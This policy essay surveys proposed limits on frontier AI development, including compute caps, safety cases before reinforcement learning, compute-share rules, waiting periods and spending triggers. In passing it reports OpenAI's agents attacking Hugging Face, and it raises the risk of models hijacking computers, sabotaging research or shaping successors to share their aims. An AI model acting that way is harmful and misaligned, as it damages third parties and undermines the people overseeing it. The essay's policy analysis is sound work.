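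Under the human exception, a developer might pay editors to revise the AI-written text and then argue that the count should restart, so a regulator would have to define a "significant" change. Aguirre's count also excludes trial models that a person decides to discard. If a developer trained ten models with 2 × 10^26 FLOP each and a researcher chose the best, that model would count as 2 × 10^26 FLOP, although the developer had used ten times as much in total.

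The method does address one way of getting around a training cap. A developer could train a smaller model and let it use more compute to reason about each question, which often improves its answers. Aguirre's cap applies to all the compute behind an output, including this reasoning. The small model in the example would have 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP left for a single answer, which it would use up in about nine days at the fastest speed he would allow.

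### How fast a fixed number loses its meaning

The main objection to a fixed number of operations is that better algorithms get more out of each one. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The time it takes for a run to become equivalent to one ten times larger today is then

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

After about two years, a developer could obey a 10^24 FLOP ban and still get a model that would take 10^25 FLOP today.

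The actual rate is uncertain. The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. A tenfold gain would take about 17 months at the fast end and almost four years at the slow end. The nine-month doubling cited earlier for algorithmic improvements, about 2.5 times a year, falls within this range. Aguirre cites the same rate for image recognition and says that if it also held for the most capable AI systems, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

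Averages also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, provided a 7.2-fold saving in compute by itself. That is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A regulator might have little warning of the next such jump.

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. Aguirre cites a finding that the cost of a given amount of computing performance has fallen by about 30 percent a year. If that continued alongside a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.3 million in three years, which many more organisations could afford.

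Another weakness of compute ceilings is that a more capable model may take less compute to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it came later and was more capable. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by expanding reinforcement learning than by another, larger pretraining run. If a regulator had set an approval ceiling between the two totals, OpenAI would have needed permission for GPT-4.5 but not for the more capable GPT-5. Epoch thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

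The objection is strongest against a flat cap, which is supposed to keep everyone below a certain level of capability. An approval ceiling can still be useful after it becomes outdated. The largest runs would still need approval, and those below the ceiling would mostly belong to developers catching up with models the approver had already examined. If those earlier models had turned out to be dangerous, the regulator would know to lower the ceiling. Relying on this too heavily would be risky, because a leading developer can also move ahead with less compute, as happened with GPT-5.

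### Lowering the cap

One answer is to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. If progress continued at a factor of three a year, the threshold for the MIRI ban would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years. After a little over four years it would reach 10^22, the amount anyone could initially use without approval. The largest cluster permitted outside monitored facilities would also have to shrink, from 16 H100 chips to one in about two and a half years.

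Scher and colleagues do not think compute caps alone could work indefinitely, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They therefore want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence, including research on more efficient algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which might make a ban possible to monitor. The ban would drastically restrict science, but a permanent compute cap would probably not work without it.

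A regulator could also get the rate wrong. Suppose it reduced a cap by a factor of three every year for three years. The cap would end up about 4.5 times stricter than intended if algorithms had improved at the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range, and more than five times too loose if they had improved at the fast end. Reviewing the cap each year, using evidence from recent models, would probably be better than writing a schedule into law.

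### Measuring capability instead

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass certain limits based on capability until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reported that he wanted to base these limits on perplexity, along with other measurements.

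Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8.

Perplexity has an advantage over most tests of capability because a developer can check it repeatedly during training. A rule could require the developer to stop when perplexity fell to a set level and continue only with approval. If a new algorithm made training twice as efficient, the model would reach that level sooner, and the regulator would not have to change the threshold.

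But developers could not simply compare their figures. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of

8^(1000/1250) ≈ 5.3

The second model looks better only because it divides the text into smaller pieces. A common standard could correct for this, for instance by measuring prediction per character. It would also have to specify the text.

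Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A perplexity limit could therefore miss the kind of improvement that made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has published its own models' perplexity over time, but InfoCom notes that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them.

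Altman and Brockman developed the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be how well people can monitor the model. They do not say who would judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, or what would happen to a company that went ahead without demonstrating them. The proposal would be a commitment limit measured in capability if an outside body made that judgment, but a voluntary standard if each company judged its own safeguards.

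Anthropic's Amodei published his proposals on the same day, 30 November. He called for a law barring companies from training or deploying increasingly capable systems unless they met corresponding safety standards, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. The proposals also include risk assessments before training and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The blocking power follows safety testing, so it seems to apply mainly to finished models. Whether a developer would need permission to start training depends on who decides that it has met the standards.

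### Compute as a filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute as an initial filter, but not as the sole basis for deciding which safety measures a developer must take. Pistillo and co-authors take much the same view in the law journal article discussed earlier. Few developers would face a closer review under this approach, because most never come close to the frontier.

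An imprecise threshold does less harm when it triggers a review than when it bans training runs outright. If the threshold is too low, some harmless projects go through an unnecessary review, whereas a ban would stop them entirely. Setting a review threshold too high is still dangerous, because risky models would then escape review.

Most proposals to use compute as a filter assume that the selected models will be tested after training, but a commitment limit requires a decision before training. The approver would have to review the developer's plan, including its data, training methods and safeguards, and how similar models had behaved. The compute threshold would then determine only who has to apply, and an error in it would matter less because the approver could consider algorithmic improvements case by case.

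### Safety cases before reinforcement learning

The plan the approver examines could be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Companies in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training, stating that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to be as good as a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It thinks a safety case for an AI model would be hard to make as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

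Reinforcement learning is a sensible place to start requiring approval because models often run code and use tools during it, so they can cause harm long before release. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models to test its safeguards and study those models' behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

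The guidelines require the case to cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company keeps the model contained, and how it monitors what the model does. Someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team must respond. The head of the research area (or a vice president), the head of safety, and the chief scientist then review the case. Each of them can veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

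Permission can also lapse. If nobody responds to a priority safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company should begin pausing every run that relies on that safety case. A compute cap has no equivalent, because new findings about the model don't change whether a run is below the cap.

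All three people with a veto work for OpenAI, so in terms of the delegation problem, the agent is approving its own request. The dissenting report may still help expose a weak argument. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. That would make it harder for senior managers to push a run through, but it would still not be external approval.

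The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A later post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. An internal Safety Advisory Group may take part, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

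On 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to carry out assessments that complement its safety cases. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. It will examine claims including that training did not give models an incentive to work against OpenAI's intentions. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

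These assessors could supply much of the evidence an external approver would need. For now, they can report that a safety case is weak, but OpenAI decides whether to continue training.

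## Percentage limits on how a developer divides its compute

Training caps and safety cases apply to one run at a time. A developer also uses its chips to experiment, generate data and, increasingly, run AI systems that do research. In the summer of 2026, many of the people doing this work became worried about its overall speed. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

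In the letter, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories argue that the companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter proposes no limit or approver, which may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

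In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up AI development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar flaws could hijack computers across the internet.

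Under Amodei's three-step plan, each company would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training.

A commitment limit would fit in the second step, but his summary of that step gives no figure. He also warns that some forms of coordination between rivals are legally difficult without government support. Policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, suggests an industry consortium that could enforce coordinated delays under narrow exemptions from competition law. State legislators had already urged the companies to work together, in a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

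### The AI Futures Project's split

In August the AI Futures Project proposed that each frontier company use at least 70 percent of its compute for external inference (serving customers) and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities research, which includes training new models, running experiments and using AI systems as researchers.

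For the hypothetical developer with 10^28 FLOP a year, the split would be 7 × 10^27 for customers, 2.5 × 10^27 for safety research and 5 × 10^26 for capabilities. Training one more model the size of its last would use the entire capabilities allowance, leaving nothing for experiments.

The customer minimum lets a company keep earning money while its research shrinks. It also creates a loophole, because a company could have an outside firm generate training data with its model, count that as customer use and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. Auditors working inside each company would check that inference reported as external was actually external. A company with chips but no customers yet could not train anything under this rule, so a regulator would probably have to exempt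 small companies or give them time to comply.

Raising the customer minimum to 100 percent would amount to a pause. Any compute that customers did not use would have to sit idle, so the company could not train a new model. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap, because governments could impose it with little preparation. Companies could generate large amounts of training data before the pause, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently during it, so progress might jump when it ended.

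### Why published safety research is easier to police

The safety minimum is harder to enforce. A method that makes a model better at following instructions prevents some accidents and also improves the product, so a company would have a strong incentive to count work on it as safety.

The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the research they do with their safety allowance. Suppose a company uses that allowance to find a trick that cuts training costs by 10 percent. Keeping it secret would give the company an advantage over its rivals, but if it has to publish the code, they get the same saving without paying for the computing. This makes capabilities research a poor use of the safety allowance. An auditor mostly has to check whether the company published its results, which is much easier than deciding what each project was for.

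However, a company that must publish everything may keep its best models and code out of its safety experiments, so researchers would learn less about the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to tolerate even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish their results and most of their code, with exceptions approved in advance for things like a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to keep more private. If the arrangement produced useful safety work, the government could raise the minimum to 25 percent.

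The group thinks it would be about as good for companies to keep their safety research private and for auditors to estimate how much it could improve the companies' own models. But this would require much of the judgment that publication avoids.

### What the split might achieve

To estimate the effects, the AI Futures Project assumed that the minimums begin once companies fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The project also assumed that safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them, equal to a fifth of the safety compute. The company would then progress as if it spent 10 percent of its compute on capabilities.

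On these assumptions, the minimums give safety work much more time, though mostly at an early stage. The estimate comes from the group's own model of AI progress and depends heavily on how much of the safety compute advances capabilities. If half of it did, the effective share would be 17.5 percent.

### Keeping new models out of AI research

As an alternative to the compute shares, the AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use AI systems for AI research only if those systems finished training at least nine months earlier. In the group's modelling, this rule allows faster progress than the compute shares at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones.

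The restriction tightens automatically as progress accelerates, which is when the group most wants to slow down. Suppose the length of the tasks that new models can complete doubles every four months. In nine months it grows by a factor of 2^(9/4), or 4.8, so researchers would have to work with models that handle tasks about a fifth as long as the newest ones do. If AI research sped up so much that the length doubled every month, the newest models would handle tasks 2^9, or 512, times as long as the researchers' models could. Someone who doubts that AI will ever accelerate its own development also has less reason to object, because without that acceleration the rule would hold researchers back less.

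The wait also delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. Customers would probably get a new model before the company's researchers could use it, which would give the public time to find its flaws.

Amodei proposed a shorter version on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. The table compares the three periods without accounting for the rule's effect on the speed of progress.

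| Waiting period | Gap if task length doubles every four months | Gap if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own trial) | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| Nine months (AI Futures Project) | 4.8 times | 512 times |

Fourteen days would give staff some time to study a new model, but it would barely slow research at current speeds. Even 90 days is a mild restriction unless progress accelerates sharply.

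An auditor would have to decide what counts as AI research. A model that fixes a bug in the software that prepares training data has helped to build its successor, while one that fixes the payroll system presumably has not. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction. It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

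### What an approval step would add

The two minimums together cap capabilities research at 5 percent, and a company cannot apply for permission to exceed the cap. The government could change the percentages as it measured how fast capabilities were growing, but the changes would apply to every company.

A commitment limit would set the same 5 percent ceiling but let a developer apply to exceed it. Suppose the hypothetical developer wants to retrain its last model with a design that takes twice as much compute but lets people follow the model's reasoning. The retraining would need 10^27 FLOP, or 10 percent of the developer's compute for the year. A flat cap would rule this out even if the new design were plainly safer. An approver could allow it for one year, lower the customer minimum to 65 percent to make room, and require the developer to stop using the old model internally. An approver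 could also end a model's nine-month wait early if its tests went well.

Embedded auditors would already know what a company was doing with its chips, so they could review an application for an exception with less work than a regulator starting from nothing. A cap as tight as 5 percent would also block many worthwhile projects, so exceptions would be more valuable.

But exceptions would weaken the main attraction of a percentage limit, which is that every company has the same one. If one company got 10 percent, its rivals would apply for 10 percent too, and an approver would find it awkward to refuse. A government could also favour a company it liked. An approval step would probably work best if the rules allowed exceptions only for certain reasons, such as replacing a model with a safer one.

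Amodei's waiting period may include something like an approval step. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, a qualified agency could extend the wait, but if it did nothing, the company could use its model after 60 or 90 days. The agency would then have the power to delay the model, but the company would not need anyone's permission to use it.

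### Simpler and conditional versions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has also proposed a simpler split that would require companies to use 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research and development. He suggested it in an interview recorded as the July letter came out (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). An auditor would only have to separate customers' use from the company's own, and nobody would have to define safety research or publish it.

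An 80/20 rule doesn't protect safety research, because a company could put the whole 20 percent into capabilities, four times what the August proposal allows. Under competitive pressure, many companies probably would. The rule might still be a good way to start, since it would show whether auditors can measure external inference.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, prefers a conditional rule. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff towards serving customers, building new applications, making AI research safer or preparing society for more capable models. IFP does not propose percentages or an approver.

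IFP recommends this approach because the evidence is mixed. It cites a simple METR forecast in which AI systems do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, but also notes that Epoch AI's measurements showed no recent speedup in capabilities as of August 2026. If automation turns out to be slow or harmless, a conditional rule imposes very little burden. IFP also worries that without a plan, a frightened public could demand a much cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

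Waiting for a threshold is risky because, as the AI Futures Project points out, by the time everyone agrees that companies have reached a milestone, they may have passed more dangerous ones. A government may also change its mind in the meantime. The group's members disagree about whether aggressive limits would already be worthwhile, but they all support trying moderate ones immediately, including a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent. A trial would be valuable even if stricter limits wait for a threshold, because a threshold is of little use if nobody knows how to carry out the response.

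### How a growing fleet weakens a percentage

A fixed share also grows with the company. Suppose a developer's total compute grows 2.5 times a year, which is an assumption for illustration. If today's fleet of chips counts as 1, a 5 percent share reaches that size after t years, where

0.05 × 2.5^t = 1

t = ln 20 / ln 2.5 ≈ 3.3 years

| Years from now | Total fleet | 5 percent share | 20 percent share |
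|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 0.78 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 2.0 | 7.8 |

After a little over three years, the developer could use as much compute for capabilities as its entire fleet provides today. Under Kokotajlo's 80/20 rule, it could do so in less than two years.

A percentage limit therefore sets research back once and then lets it grow as fast as before. If the developer used half its compute for capabilities before the rule, cutting that to 5 percent would set it back by a factor of ten, or about two and a half years of growth. Better algorithms would shorten the delay. If algorithmic progress kept making compute three times as productive every year, the 5 percent share would match today's whole fleet in about a year and a half. It would probably take longer than that, since a company with less compute for experiments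 should also find new algorithms more slowly.

To hold capabilities compute constant, a regulator would have to cut the share from 5 percent to 2 percent after one year, 0.8 percent after two and 0.32 percent after three. Companies would resist this more each year, as more of their chips became unavailable for research. The AI Futures Project's plan to adjust the minimums using measured capabilities seems more sensible, because the regulator could respond to better algorithms as well as to more chips. But the plan would need reliable measurements, and companies would have a reason to manipulate them.

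### What happens if the limit ends

A percentage limit diverts chips to customers, but a company could quickly move them to research if the government lifted the limit. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to Plan A, an earlier proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree to pause improvements in AI software from about 2030, while both countries kept building data centres.

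The concern is that if the deal collapsed, the compute built up by then would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Total compute would have grown about a hundredfold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times as fast, shortening a year-long transition to about two weeks. By 2040 compute would have grown another hundredfold, and the same transition would take less than a day.

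The August proposal applies to one country and would not last as long, but the same estimate works for it. If the fleet grows by a factor of g while the limit is in force, the transition speeds up by a factor of 5^(log₁₀ g). With growth of 2.5 times a year:

| Limit lasts | Fleet grows | Transition speeds up | A 12-month transition takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 6.3 months |
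| 2 years | 6.3 times | 3.6 times | 3.3 months |
| 3.3 years | 20 times | 8 times | 1.5 months |

A one-year limit would postpone the transition by up to a year and then shorten it by almost six months. People would have more time in total but less during the transition, when the AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the limit. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't add much risk. But if a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual, with a 10 percent risk of extinction, a stock of unused chips could cause a dangerous explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

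Kokotajlo accepts the problem and replies that the build-up should be reversible. He told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal breaks down, the countries should destroy the data centres built after it was made. Under Plan A, American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. The AI Futures Project thinks reversibility is less important for domestic limits, which could gain only about a year. The table supports this view, provided that the limit ends within a year.

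Forethought doubts that a government would go through with destroying its data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to sacrifice its own data centres, and the United States might already have copied its best models elsewhere. Forethought leans towards stopping the growth in chips first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could build more data centres later, but persuading them to demolish existing ones would be very difficult. A percentage limit doesn't stop growth in chips, so a regulator worried about it would also have to limit the size of the chip fleet.

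### Competition with China

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. InfoCom reports that President Trump has used this argument against strict rules. The American lead is not large. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei puts it at rarely more than six to 12 months. The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks the American lead is big enough to allow a slowdown. Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and adopting American algorithms, so slowing American companies would slow them too. If the United States stopped completely, the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up. American companies also cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government, so if they race ahead, China may get the same models soon afterwards. A slower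 pace would give the companies time to improve their security. Amodei would add stricter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and would cut off remote access from China to data centres.

These arguments are fairly persuasive for a limit that lasts several months. They are weaker for a longer one, because the estimate of a year is uncertain and Chinese developers may become less dependent on American research. The AI Futures Project's fallback is for the United States to speed up again if China is about to take the lead. But lifting the limit hurriedly under pressure from a rival would cause the sudden release of stored compute that Forethought fears, and American companies would have little time to be careful just when they had the most chips.

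An agreement with China would avoid this, but Beijing responded badly to Amodei's September essay. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China may also see no need for a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on Plan A, notes that China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and may not believe that trailing by eight months in AI would be fatal. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement.

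The essay also complains that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. If American regulators considered a Chinese training method dangerous and Chinese regulators did not, the two presidents would have to bargain, with the destruction of each other's data centres as the final threat. The author replied that even such a loose arrangement would be better than the present one. Percentage limits might help a little, since two governments could negotiate over a number more easily than over the safety of a new technique.

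### Lost benefits and distrust of regulators

If better models would help scientists find cures sooner, slower research also means that people will die who could have lived. Amodei takes this seriously, in part because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

A customer minimum of 70 percent is a partial answer. It would give hospitals, laboratories and other users more access to existing models, and Kokotajlo thinks that even today's AI would, over 20 years, transform society about as much as the internet did. But the minimum would not give users the discoveries that only better models could make. Supporters of pacing reply that they want to prevent an extreme acceleration and would accept progress faster than today's. Policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, describes the slowdown he has in mind this way. A limit that starts once AI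 research has accelerated may allow such progress, but a 5 percent share imposed now would almost certainly make progress slower than it is today.

Other critics distrust whoever would set the pace. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI, and that established companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Equal percentages partly favour the leaders because they have the most chips. Karpf (2026), by contrast, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race and that the industry should not be left to regulate itself. His point is a good reason to have outside auditors and a legal limit instead of a voluntary one.

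Some people think pacing is far too weak. AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that the situation is now so dangerous that a company should stop capabilities research even if its rivals continue, because that would make it easier for them to stop too. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November proposals by again calling for the superintelligence ban he and Bernie Sanders have proposed.

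### The position in December 2026

The Trump administration has refused to slow development. Alberto reports that Trump responded to the September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected research to continue, with companies perhaps withholding new capabilities from the public. That would be nearly the opposite of the AI Futures Project's plan, because companies would have better models than their customers and could use them for research first.

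The companies have taken some steps on their own. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue during the delay, which will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also released two new frontier models in November, and Google has released four since mid-October.

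None of the five principles for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November would set percentages for how a developer divides its compute. The closest are the waiting period and a rule that would tie further progress to better safeguards. According to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. That may improve the chances of a law along these lines, although Trump could veto it.

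## Limits on capital and data-centre construction

A regulator that wanted to slow the growth of a developer's chip fleet would have to limit the developer's spending on computing or its construction of data centres. Developers commit this money years before they train the models it is meant for, so a limit on spending could take effect much earlier than one on training or release. But it would also be less precise, because the same data centre can serve customers, run safety experiments or train a dangerous model.

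### Why developers commit money so early

In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its revenue was running at roughly $20 billion a year. Developers sign such contracts early because large amounts of compute take years to arrange. The table gives estimates that Epoch AI made in 2025.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
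|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. There are large exceptions, such as xAI's Colossus data centre, which the company built in 122 days.

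Suppose a developer signs a contract in January 2027 for a $20 billion data centre that opens in mid-2029, then trains a model there for six months. If only the model's release needs approval, the regulator makes its first decision about three years after the contract, when the developer has spent most of the money and will argue that a refusal would ruin it. The UK Treasury requires departments to seek consent early partly to avoid this situation. The pressure to approve may be weaker for a data centre than for a half-built bridge, since the developer could still use the chips to run older models.

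An approver reviewing the contract would have much less information than one deciding later, because they would have to judge a model that nobody has designed yet. If better algorithms make compute three times as productive every year, a data centre that takes two and a half years to build will, by the time it opens, do work that would need one about 16 times as large today.

Epoch AI expects investors to proceed in steps, perhaps increasing compute tenfold, checking the returns and then deciding whether to continue. A regulator could hold its own review at the same points, when the developer has to stop and raise money anyway. The investors' checks would not replace that review, because investors are checking for profit and a dangerous model could be very profitable.

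The effect of a limit also depends on whose spending the regulator counts. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster in Microsoft's cloud, so a limit on OpenAI's own construction would not have covered that cluster. A limit on capital would have to include long rental contracts as well as purchases.

### Spending as a trigger

A law can use spending to decide which companies it covers without limiting what they spend. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers themselves rather than particular models or uses. Its sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

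They argue that compute thresholds already miss some capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 1047. A threshold based directly on dangerous capabilities would instead give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

Some risks also come from the company as a whole. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might combine a highly capable model that lacks knowledge of biological weapons with a weaker one that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can reasonably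 approve drugs one at a time.

A developer might try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. They are more concerned that cheap models could become dangerous. The threshold would miss the many small developers able to build such models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

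In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) combined the two kinds of threshold in a policy framework written mainly for the US government. Its proposed rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The table shows how both tests would apply to four hypothetical developers, assuming all their research is on general-purpose AI.

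| Largest model | AI revenue | Yearly R&D | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $50 million | $1.2 billion | Covered | Covered |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | $800 million | $600 million | Not covered | Covered |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP | $50 million | $3 billion | Covered | Not covered |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | $100 million | $300 million | Not covered | Not covered |

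The third developer may be preparing to train a much larger model, or it may have found a way to build a powerful one with little compute. Anthropic's test would not cover it until it trained a larger model, although Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be needed. The fourth developer has a model above the EU's threshold, but neither test covers it because it has little money.

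Neither test requires developers to get approval before spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what duties should follow, and mention possibilities from disclosure to the intensive licensing used for nuclear plants. Anthropic's rules would require testing, publication and independent evaluation, and include several options for blocking unsafe models. A developer that crossed the $1 billion threshold could then spend $100 billion if it met those duties.

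A dollar figure works better as a trigger than as a ceiling. At the rates of progress assumed earlier for hardware and algorithms, $1 billion would buy about 18 times as much effective compute after two years, while a fixed ceiling in FLOP would allow only nine times as much. The leading companies will probably keep spending far more than $1 billion, so a trigger would still apply to them, but a spending ceiling would soon permit models it was meant to prevent.

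### The proposed federal moratorium

The strictest US proposal to limit construction is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the country, including projects already under way. Sanders introduced it in the Senate in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez's office announced the House version in June (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

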